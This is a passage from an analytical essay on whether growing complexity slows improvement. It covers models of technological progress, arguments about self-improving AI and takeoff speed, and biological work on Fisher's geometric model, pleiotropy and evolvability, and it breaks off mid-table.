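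They also listed the difficulties. Nobody can measure γ separately, and nobody counts attempts, so researchers have to use production, spending or time in place of attempts. The value of *d* also depends on how finely the engineer divides the product. A car described as systems, such as electrical and fuel, has a different design complexity from the same car described bolt by bolt. Jessika Trancik, one of the four, told MIT News when the paper came out that the group was testing the theory on real products. She thought the theory was, for the time being, most useful for comparing technologies with similar components, such as two kinds of solar cell.

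Basnet and Magee (2016) ran the first empirical test in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*. They used an extended model in which the supply of new ideas grows exponentially. Performance then grows exponentially too, but coupling divides the rate, which slows improvement without ever stopping it. For example, if attempts double every year and γ is 1, an uncoupled technology halves its cost every year, and one with a *d* of 5 halves its cost every five years.

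Basnet and Magee had annual rates of improvement for 27 technologies, ranging from 3 to 65 percent, but could find a design structure matrix for only one. They therefore estimated coupling from the text of each technology's 100 most-cited patents. They counted six words that inventors often use when one part of a design interferes with another: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which means the word count explains roughly 30 percent of the variation in rates. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

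This is moderate support for the model, and the measure is crude. Aircraft, power transmission and milling machines, which had some of the highest counts, are much older than CT scanners, MRI and 3D printing, which had some of the lowest. In an old field, inventors have used up the easy improvements and have a long record of earlier faults to cite, so age alone might produce both slow progress and patents that mention many faults. The random selections don't rule this out, because they all come from the same 27 technologies. Basnet and Magee (2017) found a correlation but claimed a cause in the title of the published version, *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. A later work, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), still describes the effect as something researchers have conjectured.

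Basnet and Magee also give a physical reason, taken from the engineer Daniel Whitney, why some machines are more coupled than others. A jet engine or a power tool handles a lot of energy. Each part must match the electrical or mechanical properties of the next to pass that energy on efficiently, so changing one means changing the other. Leaked heat and vibration are powerful enough to do damage, and limits on weight and size force designers to give one part several jobs. A computer chip, by contrast, handles information at very low power, so its designers can accept some loss of efficiency and deliberately mismatch neighbouring parts so that they hardly affect one another.

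An AI's program is more like the chip, since software has no weight and its parts do not heat one another. But the chip stays modular only because its designers can tolerate some waste. An AI trying to get the most intelligence out of fixed hardware might have to make its parts share work, as in Yudkowsky's ideal program with no repetitions. Its parts would then depend more on one another as it became more efficient.

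### How systems become more coupled

The argument that complexity slows improvement requires coupling both to slow progress and to rise as a system improves. McNerney and colleagues kept coupling constant, but they suggested comparing successive versions of the same design. They predicted that progress would slow down or speed up as the coupling changed.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how large programs changed over the years, and concluded that a program in continual use becomes more complex unless people work to prevent it. Programmers under pressure add a feature in the quickest way, which often means making one part of the program depend on another. The next programmer then has one more dependency to worry about. Lehman's law supports premise 1 of the slowing argument, that improvement brings complexity, but only where people don't work to prevent that complexity.

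The trial-and-error model gives an idea of how much effort is worth putting into keeping a program's parts separate. Take two programs with γ = 1 that have each been through 1,000 attempts at improvement. Each change involves five parts in the first program and six in the second. To halve its cost, the first needs 31,000 more attempts and the second needs 63,000. The first program's team could put as much effort into keeping its parts separate as into improving them, the equivalent of 62,000 attempts in all, and still finish slightly sooner. If they kept dividing their effort this way, the next halving would take them less than half the effort it would take the second team.

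But growing complexity is not always a sign of neglect. W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated the evolution of logic circuits towards several design goals. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that complex circuits appeared in their simulation only after circuits of intermediate complexity, and then replaced simpler ones that did less. This supports the enabling side, because each new level of complexity made the next one possible. But the simulation did not track how fast performance improved, so it does not show whether later steps took more work than earlier ones.

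### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument based on complexity in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. Kurzweil held that technological progress accelerates so fast that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the century's opening years.

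AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take an enormous acceleration in neuroscience. Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" made that unlikely, because each discovery shows that the next level is more complicated. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, and that understanding its structure is "getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain would need much the same knowledge, since a scan is of little use unless people know how the parts behave. They thought the brake also applied to AI built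 from scratch.

Allen's complexity brake is a claim about how hard it is to understand a fixed object. Neuroscientists discover more that they have to explain as they study the brain, but the brain itself does not become more complicated. The slowing argument, by contrast, concerns an object that becomes harder to change as it improves. Both arguments apply to a seed AI, which has to understand itself in order to improve. AI Impacts, however, judged Allen's case too qualitative to support a conclusion about any particular date, since progress could be slow, with a long way to go, and still reach the singularity by 2045.

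Kurzweil replied that the brain contains much less design than its size suggests. He had made the same point a year earlier against the biologist P. Z. Myers, arguing that the brain's connections show "massive redundancy", with the same patterns occurring again and again. Myers quotes him in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) and agrees that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays. But he points out that every neuron also differs from its neighbours, and that the genome does not specify these differences. He argues that they matter because a brain made of identical copies of one neuron would not work.

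Both can be right, because they describe different things. The instructions for growing a brain may be fairly short, while a description of a particular adult brain is very long. An engineer who wants to grow new minds and see which are best can work with the short instructions, but one who wants to correct a particular fault in an adult mind needs at least part of the long description.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan, model and simulate a system without understanding it. That may be enough to copy a mind at its present level. But improving it requires finding the right change, and people who don't understand the mind have to search for it.

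### Machines that build more complex machines

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann addressed an older and more basic doubt about whether a machine can make anything more complicated than itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex. This counts against the argument that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last. The argument is that if machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B, along with equipment to read the description and carry it out, so A seems bound to be more complicated than B.

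Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing a machine that floats in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of elementary parts. Unit A builds any machine whose description it receives, unit B copies descriptions, and unit C controls the other two. C has A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the machine reproduces. The design avoids an endless regress, in which every description would have to contain a description of itself, because A follows the description as instructions and B copies the same description without interpreting it.

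If the description also covers another machine F, the parent builds both a copy of itself and F. Von Neumann thought this illustrated his critical size, below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. He offered it as a first step towards a theory, and *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved that such a threshold exists in a formal model.

The result removes the objection in principle, but it concerns building a more complex machine, not designing one. Von Neumann noted that when a machine builds something more complex than itself, the extra complexity comes from the instructions that someone gives it. An AI that improves itself has to write those instructions, and his design offers no way to do this except through random changes to the description. He observed that random changes to the description of A, B and C are usually lethal, while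 changes to the description of F leave the machine able to reproduce. Because F is separate from the machinery of reproduction, it can change without putting the whole machine at risk.

In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann gave an example of extra parts making a machine more dependable. A computer that makes one error in every 10^10 operations will make about 100 errors in a problem that takes 10^12 operations, so its answer is useless. If three such computers compare results after every operation and follow the majority, the chance of a failure during the problem is about one in 33 million. The system has three times as many parts, but an engineer who understands one computer understands nearly the whole system.

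*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines the search for better instructions. AI researchers had tried for decades to write programs that improved themselves, but every program had eventually stopped improving. Many therefore dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Lenat's EURISKO and its predecessor AM had come closest. Hall thought that such programs stall because each discovery gives them more to build on, and so more combinations to search through. He saw the same limit in programs that write code by imitating evolution.

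The number of combinations to try can grow very quickly as a program gains settings. A program with ten settings and five options for each has about 10 million combinations, while one with twenty such settings has about 95 trillion. But if the twenty settings form two groups of ten that do not affect each other, and a test can score each group separately, about 20 million trials are enough.

Evolution was one of Hall's reasons for thinking that a machine could get past the ceiling. It also searches and builds on what it finds, so it "should have run out of steam" with single-celled life. Because it did not, Hall inferred that some technique keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers could probably adapt it for software. The separate groups in the example are one candidate. But evolution had billions of years and vast populations, so it may also have coped with a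 larger search by trying more possibilities. We therefore can't infer from its success how much of the search it avoided.

Hall found another argument more compelling. The scientific community as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, so machines that worked together in the same way could also improve without limit. This argument has little to do with complexity, but it led him to expect a slower takeoff than other writers did. He thought a single mind, however fast, could get stuck in its own habits of thought, as individual scientists do. A scientific community gets past this because its members have different habits. He therefore expected unlimited improvement to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

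### Is software easy to change?

People can edit a program in seconds but can hardly improve a brain at all. Programs seem easy to change partly because ordinary ones are much simpler than the people who write them. Physically, putting the right marks on a disk is not obviously easier than putting the right matter in place in a brain. Programmers manage it because programming languages let them express a change in terms they can follow, and the simplicity of the programs made such languages possible. An AI that rewrites itself loses this advantage, even though it is software, because the program is now as complex as the mind that reads it.

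Software keeps other advantages however complex it becomes. Unlike a person, an AI can make a thousand copies of itself, change a setting in each, and keep the one that performs best, without knowing why it is better. If the AI came from a training process, its designers also know that process, which may be much simpler than the mind it produced.

These methods replace understanding with trial and error, which is where coupling between parts does the most harm. An AI that understands its own design can predict which parts a change will upset and repair them, as a programmer does. Without that understanding, it must search for a version in which all the parts happen to work together, and the more coupled they are, the more versions it has to test. If each test requires training a new system or waiting for results from the outside world, even a thousand copies of the AI may not be enough to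 find a version that works.

### What modular design can recover

Among the kinds of complexity in these arguments, only coupling between parts makes each improvement harder than the last. Extra parts add a fixed amount of difficulty, and a long description makes a system hard to understand, which matters most when many parts interact. Redesigning a system into modules should therefore recover much of the lost speed. In McNerney and colleagues' model with γ = 1, if each change involves two parts instead of five, halving the cost takes four times as many attempts instead of 32. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation, drew this lesson, telling MIT News that firms should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones.

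A reader of the LessWrong post *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?* asked how much of the slowing an AI could avoid by designing itself for easy maintenance. Nobody has measured this. In the model, some slowing would remain, because even fully independent parts become harder to improve as they get better. The AI would also have to untangle the right part, since the long-run rate of improvement depends on the worst one. Some coupling may be useful too. If an AI's skills all draw on the same knowledge, separating them could make it less capable.

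The post also quotes Hanson's comparison of a mind to a city, whose parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough "to manage a vast redesign". If he is right, the systems that most need untangling are also the hardest to untangle. An AI might still untangle such a system by removing one dependency at a time. Many of these steps would bring no immediate gain, so a process that keeps only changes that help at once, like the random search in the model, would discard them. A designer who plans ahead could accept them for the sake of later improvements.

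## Do complex organisms adapt more slowly?

Biologists have their own version of the argument that coupling slows progress by making improvements rarer, with natural selection in place of the engineer. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher asked how often a random change would help an organism that has to suit its surroundings in many ways at once. Seventy years later the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr worked out from Fisher's answer that complex organisms should adapt more slowly than simple ones. The argument depends largely on how many traits a typical mutation changes, and biologists have had good data on that for only about twenty years.

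### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Complexity in this model is n, the number of traits that must jointly fit the environment. The organism lies at a distance z from the optimum, the combination of traits that best suits the environment. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

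With three traits, the chance of this is ½(1 − r/2z). A very small step is almost as likely to help as to harm, while a step as long as 2z or longer can never help. Fisher thought three dimensions far too few even for a single organ such as the eye. When n is large, the chance is approximately

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so 1 − Φ(x) is the share above it. The formula uses the bell curve because the part of a random step that points towards the optimum varies between mutations in almost exactly this pattern. In simulations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (arzwa, 2021), the match was already very good with ten traits.

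Suppose an organism is 10 units from its optimum and its mutations are 2 units long, so that r/z is 0.2. A mutation at right angles to the line towards the optimum leaves the organism slightly farther away, at √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2 units. A mutation therefore helps only if it moves the organism more than 0.2 units along that line towards the optimum.

The more traits an organism has, the less of a random step points in any one direction. With n traits, the typical amount is 2/√n units, which is 0.4 with 25 traits, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 400. A mutation must move at least 0.2 units in the right direction to help. The chance that a random step does so is about 45 percent with three traits, 31 percent with 25, 16 percent with 100 and 2 percent with 400.

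### Orr's cost of complexity

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears, because its first few carriers may die young or fail to pass it on. If it raises their *fitness*, the number of offspring they can expect to leave, by 1 percent, it has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading through the whole population. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out in 1983 that Fisher had overlooked this risk of loss. Small mutations are more likely to help than large ones, but the helpful ones are also more likely to be lost, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

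Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the cost of complexity*, combined Fisher's geometry with this effect. He multiplied the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation spreads, and the distance the population gains when one does. All three fall as n rises. In arzwa's derivation, the distance to the optimum shrinks at the rate

dz/dt ≈ −(2r²/n) · M(x) · z, where x = r√n / 2z

Time t is the number of mutations that have occurred, and M(x) is a quantity that gets smaller as x grows. The number of traits appears twice, once as a divisor and once inside x, so the speed of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. For the organism in the example, the equation gives these results:

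| Traits (n) | Chance that a mutation helps | Speed of adaptation, compared with 25 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | 1/11 |
| 400 | 2% | 1/580 |

Smaller mutations would suit more complex organisms better, because the best mutation size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of traits. But smaller mutations also bring less improvement. Even if every organism's mutations were the best size for it, the speed of adaptation would fall as 1/n², so an organism with four times as many traits would adapt 16 times more slowly.

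Orr's result depends on several simplifying assumptions. The traits are independent, and the single optimum never moves. Each mutation either spreads or disappears before the next one arises, and harmful mutations never spread by chance. The comparison also assumes that simple and complex organisms have mutations of the same size and start equally far from the optimum.

The assumption biologists have questioned most is that every mutation can affect every trait. *Pleiotropy* is the effect of one gene or mutation on several traits. For example, the mutations that cause cystic fibrosis damage the lungs and make men infertile. Orr assumed *universal* pleiotropy, under which an organism resembles the tangled payroll program, where changing any function may affect all the others.

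Orr's assumption that the optimum stays still also matters. In his model, complex organisms take smaller steps than simple ones, but in *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum* they take larger ones. Helpful mutations are rarer in a complex organism, so the optimum moves further away while the population waits for one, and larger steps become useful. The larger steps therefore don't show that complex organisms adapt more easily.

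### Does adaptation come in large steps?

In his dispute with Hanson over large and small insights, Yudkowsky relied on a press release about an earlier result of Orr's, from 1998. He had just argued that evolution stays nearly still for long periods and then leaps, and he took the result as confirmation.

Orr studied the sizes of the mutations that a population accumulates on its way to the optimum. They follow a nearly exponential distribution, with a few large mutations and progressively more at smaller sizes. In such a distribution, the largest fifth of the mutations make up slightly more than half of the combined size of all the mutations, and the smallest half make up only 15 percent. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few large steps can account for much of the progress.

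But the small steps are still necessary. In *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, Orr (1999) simulated organisms with 25 traits whose average mutation was a tenth as long as the starting distance to the optimum. He collected more than 12,000 successful mutations from 200 to 500 journeys, so an average journey took at least two dozen steps. The sizes of these mutations were distributed nearly exponentially whether he stopped the populations 75, 90 or 95 percent of the way to the optimum.

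The evidence from nature that Orr reviewed is also mixed. Insects of at least three orders became resistant to the same class of insecticide through the same change in the same gene. The striking differences between maize and its wild ancestor come from as few as five regions of the genome. In two species of monkeyflower, a few genetic factors with large effects, probably along with many with smaller effects, seem to account for much of the difference between the flowers. Humans imposed the selection in the first two cases, and some biologists suspect that such harsh selection favours large mutations. Orr had few examples without human involvement, but most of these also pointed to some large effects.

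Yudkowsky's argument also depends on large steps continuing, because he expected each breakthrough to make more breakthroughs possible. In Orr's model, large steps tend to come early, when the population is far from the optimum and a large step is less likely to overshoot it. Later steps shrink by a roughly constant proportion, the pattern Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. Fisher's geometric model could hardly produce any other pattern, because its mutations never move the optimum or change what later mutations can do.

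### Coupling and rugged landscapes

In Fisher's model, an organism can approach the optimum from any starting point by small improvements. In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a model in which this is often impossible. An organism has N genes, each with two possible versions. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of K other genes. The contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the organism's fitness is their average. Changing one gene therefore alters K + 1 contributions on average, so K + 1 corresponds to *d* in McNerney and colleagues' model.

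Biologists call the fitness of all the possible combinations a *fitness landscape*, with fitter combinations as higher ground. If K is 0, the best version of each gene doesn't depend on the other genes, so the landscape has a single peak, and a population that improves one gene at a time will reach it.

Coupling between genes adds peaks to the fitness landscape. Suppose an organism has a fitness of 0.5. Changing one gene lowers this to 0.4, and changing another lowers it to 0.3, but changing both raises it to 0.8. A population that keeps only immediate improvements will therefore stay at 0.5. When each of N genes affects every other, a landscape has 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average, which is about 93 with ten genes and about 50,000 with twenty. A population usually gets stuck on one of the lower peaks after a few steps.

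In McNerney and colleagues' model, coupling slows improvement but never stops it, because a new draw can always produce a lower cost. In Kauffman's model, each gene has only two versions, so a population can reach a peak where no single mutation improves it. It can still leave a low peak if two mutations occur together, or if a change in the environment alters the landscape.

Kauffman also found that as organisms gain genes, the peaks a population can reach stay high if K stays small. If K grows along with N, the peaks sink towards the average fitness of a random organism, which Kauffman called a complexity catastrophe. This happens because changing any gene in a fully coupled organism gives every gene a new random contribution. Fitness is the average of these contributions, and the average of many random numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always close to 0.5. In this model, organisms with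 more genes can therefore keep improving, provided that each gene interacts with only a few others.

### How many traits does a mutation change?

Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'*, tested the assumption of universal pleiotropy in mice. They crossed mice bred for large size with mice bred for small size, then looked for regions of the genome where inherited differences were associated with differences in any of 70 skeletal measurements. A conference abstract on the work, *Scaling pleiotropic effects with organismal complexity*, reports 102 such regions. Most affected only a small share of the 70 traits, and the four with the widest effects each affected between 26 and 30.

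Wagner and colleagues also measured how much each region changed the traits it affected. In Orr's model, the total size of a mutation does not depend on how many traits it affects, so a mutation that affects more traits must change each one less. In the mice, however, regions that affected more traits changed each one more. Wagner and colleagues concluded that higher organisms do not face a "cost of complexity".

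Hermisson and McGregor (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, objected that each region was large enough to contain several mutations. If two mutations each shift 20 traits by one unit and share 12 of those traits, together they look like a single mutation that affects 28 traits. Hermisson and McGregor calculated that its total length would appear to be 8 units, while a real single mutation that shifted 28 traits by one unit each would have a length of only about 5.3. Combining mutations in this way could make the effect on each trait seem to grow with the number of traits when it stays constant.

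In a reply published with the objection, Wagner and colleagues calculated that the four widest regions would each have to contain two mutations affecting about 19 traits apiece. They thought this unlikely because mutations with such wide effects were rare in the rest of their data (p = 0.002). But they could not rule it out, and they accepted a constant effect on each trait as a reasonable assumption for now. The objection does not weaken their finding that most mutations affect few traits, because if some regions contain several mutations, each mutation affects fewer traits than its region does.

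Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, used data on organisms in which researchers had disabled one gene at a time. Their largest collection of mutants covered 279 measurements of yeast cell shape in 4,718 strains, each missing a different gene. They also used data on 44 traits of nematode embryos and 308 traits of mice. Most genes affected only a small fraction of the traits, and genes that affected more traits tended to change each one by more. When they put these patterns into a model of adaptation, organisms of intermediate complexity adapted fastest.

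Complex organisms can still be at a disadvantage when each mutation affects only a few traits. Suppose the traits of the organism with 100 traits, 10 units from its optimum, form ten groups, and each mutation changes only one group. If all the groups are equally far from their best state, each is about 3.2 units away. A mutation 2 units long now disturbs fewer traits, but the group it changes also has less room for improvement, so its chance of helping is still 16 percent.

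A mutation is more likely to help if mutations that affect fewer traits are also smaller overall, so data on the size of mutations matter as much as counts of the traits they affect. Suppose an organism has 400 traits and a mutation shifts each trait it affects by 0.2 units. A mutation that affects all 400 has about a 0.003 percent chance of helping, while one that affects only ten has a 26 percent chance. Limited pleiotropy can remove most of the disadvantage of complexity, provided that mutations affecting fewer traits don't have much larger effects on each one. The mouse and yeast data support that condition.

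### What the counts may miss

Experiments can count only effects large enough to measure. William Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang, in *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012), showed that models in which every gene affects every trait, some strongly and others slightly, can produce results much like the experimental ones. They concluded that the data do not settle how far pleiotropy limits evolution.

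In *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (2023), Jianzhi Zhang, who also worked on the 2010 study, estimates how small a change in a trait selection can act on. If a 1 percent change in a trait alters fitness by 0.1 percent, then in a population with an effective size of a million, selection can act on a change of only 0.001 percent, which almost no experiment could detect.

Whether these hidden effects bring back the cost of complexity depends on their combined size. If a mutation in the organism with 400 traits shifts ten traits by 0.2 units each and the other 390 by 0.01 each, the small shifts lower its chance of helping only from 26 to 25 percent. If they are 0.1 units each, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Undetected effects are a serious problem for Wagner and Wang's conclusions only if they are common and not much smaller than the effects researchers can measure.

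Paaby and Rockman (2013) raised a different objection, that studies that leave out the genes an organism needs to survive also leave out many of the mutations with the widest effects. Jianzhi Zhang and Günter Wagner replied that a lethal mutation cannot contribute to evolution, so its effects don't matter to how evolution proceeds. Paaby and Rockman agreed that some mutations are too harmful to contribute, but argued that this shows pleiotropy does constrain evolution. Fisher's model calculates the chance that a mutation helps out of all mutations, including lethal ones, so leaving those out makes adaptation look easier than it is.

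But deletion experiments may also overstate how many traits an ordinary mutation affects, because deleting a gene removes everything it does, while a natural mutation may disturb only one of its functions. There is also no objective way to count an organism's traits. Zhang notes that biologists have no agreed rule for deciding whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms are one trait or two.

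More recent studies suggest that selection works against mutations with wide effects. Using records of human and mouse genes, Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, found that selection removes more of the changes in genes that affect many traits than in genes that affect few. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* reports an experiment that deleted 100 genes that regulate other genes in two strains of yeast. About 85 percent of the effects on the activity of other genes differed between the strains. Among natural genetic differences between the strains, newer ones affected more genes than older ones, as one would expect if selection gradually removes changes with wide effects. The amount of coupling can therefore change as organisms evolve,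 while Orr's model keeps it constant.

Neither the mouse study nor the deletion studies measured how fast organisms adapt. A direct comparison would be difficult because simple organisms tend to have far larger populations. Zhang gives typical effective population sizes of about 100,000 for vertebrates and 100 million or more for free-living bacteria. If both have the same number of mutations per individual, natural selection has at least a thousand times as many mutations to act on in the bacteria in each generation. Bacteria also reproduce much faster. Complex animals could therefore adapt more slowly even if complexity itself did not slow adaptation.

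### Diminishing returns in bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. His laboratory has grown them ever since in flasks with a small supply of glucose, moving some of each population to a fresh flask every day. It also freezes samples at regular intervals, so researchers can make the bacteria compete against their ancestors.

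Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported on the first 50,000 generations in *Science* in 2013. By then, the bacteria grew roughly 70 percent faster than their ancestor when the two competed, and more than half of that gain had come in the first 10,000 generations. A power law, which rises more and more slowly without limit, fitted this slowdown better than a curve that levels off at a maximum. When the researchers fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law predicted the later results well, while the curve with a maximum predicted too little improvement.

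They explained the slowdown by two processes. A helpful mutation brings less benefit to bacteria that are already well adapted, and bacteria with different helpful mutations compete with one another, so some of these mutations are lost. Neither process requires the bacteria to become more complex. Researchers later sequenced the bacteria and found that their genomes had become slightly shorter on average.

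Someone could easily mistake such diminishing returns for a slowdown caused by complexity. In Fisher's formula, halving the distance to the optimum lowers the chance that a mutation helps by as much as quadrupling the number of traits. If an organism with 25 traits moves from 10 units away to 5, the chance falls from 31 to 16 percent, although the organism is no more complex than before. A slowdown in one lineage therefore does not show that complexity caused it.

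The bacteria also took a large step late in the experiment. After more than 30,000 generations, one population became able to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along but which the ancestor could not use in the presence of oxygen. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported restarting evolution from frozen samples of this population. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from samples taken at 20,000 generations or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made it possible, an effect that Fisher's model leaves out.

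## How can complexity make organisms easier to change?

The citrate-eating bacteria gained their new ability through a copying error. In 2012 Lenski's group reported that the error had created a second copy of a gene for carrying citrate into the cell, next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. The original copy remained inactive in oxygen, so the improvement depended on the extra copy.

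The enabling argument holds only if this happens often and complexity is the cause. Biologists who study evolvability often treat complexity as its result. Gallagher (2009), in *Evolvability*, describes evolvability as a capacity to support evolution, "especially the evolution of life-like complexity". But biologists have also proposed several ways complexity could make further change easier.

### Spare copies of genes

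A gene that does one job may be a good starting point for another, but mutations that suit it to the new job can make it worse at the old one. *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma* (Tomanek, 2024) describes this problem as an adaptive conflict. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that gene duplication removes the conflict. One copy keeps doing the old job, while the other can accumulate mutations that selection would otherwise eliminate, a few of which may give it a new function. For example, the human eye distinguishes red from green with two light-sensitive proteins, whose genes are altered copies of a single ancestral gene.

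Far more mutations break a gene than give it a new function, so the spare copy will probably break before it becomes useful. Biologists call this Ohno's dilemma. According to *Evolutionary trajectories of teleost olfactory signaling genes shaped by long-term redundancy* (2026), most duplicated pairs eventually lose one copy, and only a minority gain new functions or divide the old ones between them.

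In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025), Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues put one or two working copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein into *E. coli*, then took the bacteria through five rounds of mutation and selection. Mutations in the first round left 74 percent of the one-copy cells dark, but only 59 percent of the two-copy cells. A two-copy cell goes dark only if both copies fail, so about 55 percent would be expected if the copies failed independently (0.74 × 0.74). The two-copy populations also became more varied and acquired some combinations of helpful mutations earlier than the one-copy populations.

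The second copy gave selection more variants to act on, as expected under the enabling argument, but it did not speed up improvement. A second copy makes a cell brighter from the start, and once Mihajlovic and colleagues allowed for this, the two-copy populations selected for green light brightened no faster than the others. After the fourth round, 81 percent of the variants they sampled had a broken copy.

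This was a hard test for Ohno's idea. Each gene acquired about two changes to its protein per round, far more than in nature, so spare copies broke quickly. The bacteria selected for green light also had no old function to preserve, so there was little conflict between old and new functions for a spare copy to resolve. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that duplication generally speeds up improvement than against Ohno's account of where new functions come from.

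### Modules and shared machinery

In 1996 Günter Wagner, who later led the mouse study, and Lee Altenberg argued that random mutation can improve a complex organism only if its genes affect its traits in a suitable pattern. In such a pattern, a gene mainly affects traits that serve one function and has little effect on the rest. The bones of a bat's fingers, for example, could then become very long while its toes stayed short. Wagner and Altenberg drew partly on programmers' finding that the same evolutionary algorithm could succeed or fail depending on how they encoded the problem.

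In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested how such an arrangement might arise. They evolved simulated logic circuits, some with a fixed goal and others with a goal that kept changing. In one version, the circuit had to report whether X differed from Y *and* Z differed from W. The *and* was then changed to *or*, and later back again. A circuit that makes the two comparisons in separate modules only has to change how it combines the results. Circuits that evolved under such switching goals became modular and adapted quickly to each switch, while those with a fixed goal usually became tangled.

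The circuits in both groups did similar work with the same kind of parts, but differed because of the history of their goals. The switching goals favoured modularity because the same smaller problems kept recurring.

Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart proposed that organisms also vary easily because they reuse the same basic machinery in many places. If a mutation lengthens a leg, the animal does not need further mutations to extend its nerves and blood vessels, because the processes that build a normal leg can also build a longer one. Blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen, and growing nerves keep the connections that work.

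An experiment on beaks illustrates the idea. In 2004 Arhat Abzhanov and colleagues reported that a growth signal called BMP4 was more active in the embryos of Darwin's finches with deep, broad beaks. When they raised its level in chicks' developing beaks, those beaks also became deeper and broader. Changing the amount of one signal altered many tissues together and still produced a beak. In Fisher's model, by contrast, a mutation that affects many traits changes them in random directions.

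This machinery makes some changes easier by making others much harder, because a mutation in a process can do more damage when more traits depend on it. The genetic code, which Yudkowsky used as an example of something evolution can hardly change, is part of the machinery that nearly all organisms share.

### Mutations that change nothing

Many mutations have no noticeable effect. An organism that tolerates mutations well is called *robust*. Andreas Wagner, who also worked on the duplication experiment, argued in 2008 that robustness can make evolution easier, although it might seem to make it harder by giving selection less to act on.

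He studied RNA, a molecule whose sequence of four kinds of chemical letters determines how it folds. A sequence of 100 letters has 300 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. If 180 of them fold into the same shape as the original, a single mutation can produce at most 120 new shapes. But a population can keep the old shape while spreading through the sequences that fold into it, and these sequences have different neighbours. Together, a thousand of them might be one mutation away from tens of thousands of new shapes. Biologists call a set of sequences that share a shape and are linked by single mutations a *neutral network*.

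Jeremy Draghi and colleagues modelled the effect in 2010 and found that robustness could either help or hinder adaptation. It helped when each individual could reach only a small share of the possible forms by mutation, because a varied population could reach more. But a completely robust population would never change.

A post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, questions whether neutral networks are common in real organisms. The usual argument is that genotypes far outnumber forms, so many genotypes must share a form. But organisms that look the same today may respond differently if the environment changes later. If each possible response counts as part of an organism's form, there may be about as many forms as genotypes. The post acknowledges that many mutations could still be nearly neutral.

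*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the main idea. Researchers evolved a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection, then selected it for a new colour. Strong selection had produced variants that folded better and tolerated more mutations, and these evolved the new colour faster. The added robustness came from improvements to the protein itself, whereas in the duplication experiment it came from a spare gene and the cells did not evolve faster.

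### A way off the peak

Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University, proposed the mechanism closest to the enabling argument. In *The geometry of evolution*, Conrad (1990) argued that adding a dimension to a fitness landscape can open an upward path from a peak where a population is stuck. He called such a path an *extradimensional bypass*.

Consider again the organism stuck at a fitness of 0.5, which would reach 0.8 if two of its genes, A and B, changed together. Now suppose it gains a third gene, C, which can also change:

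| Genes changed | Fitness if C is unchanged | Fitness if C is changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
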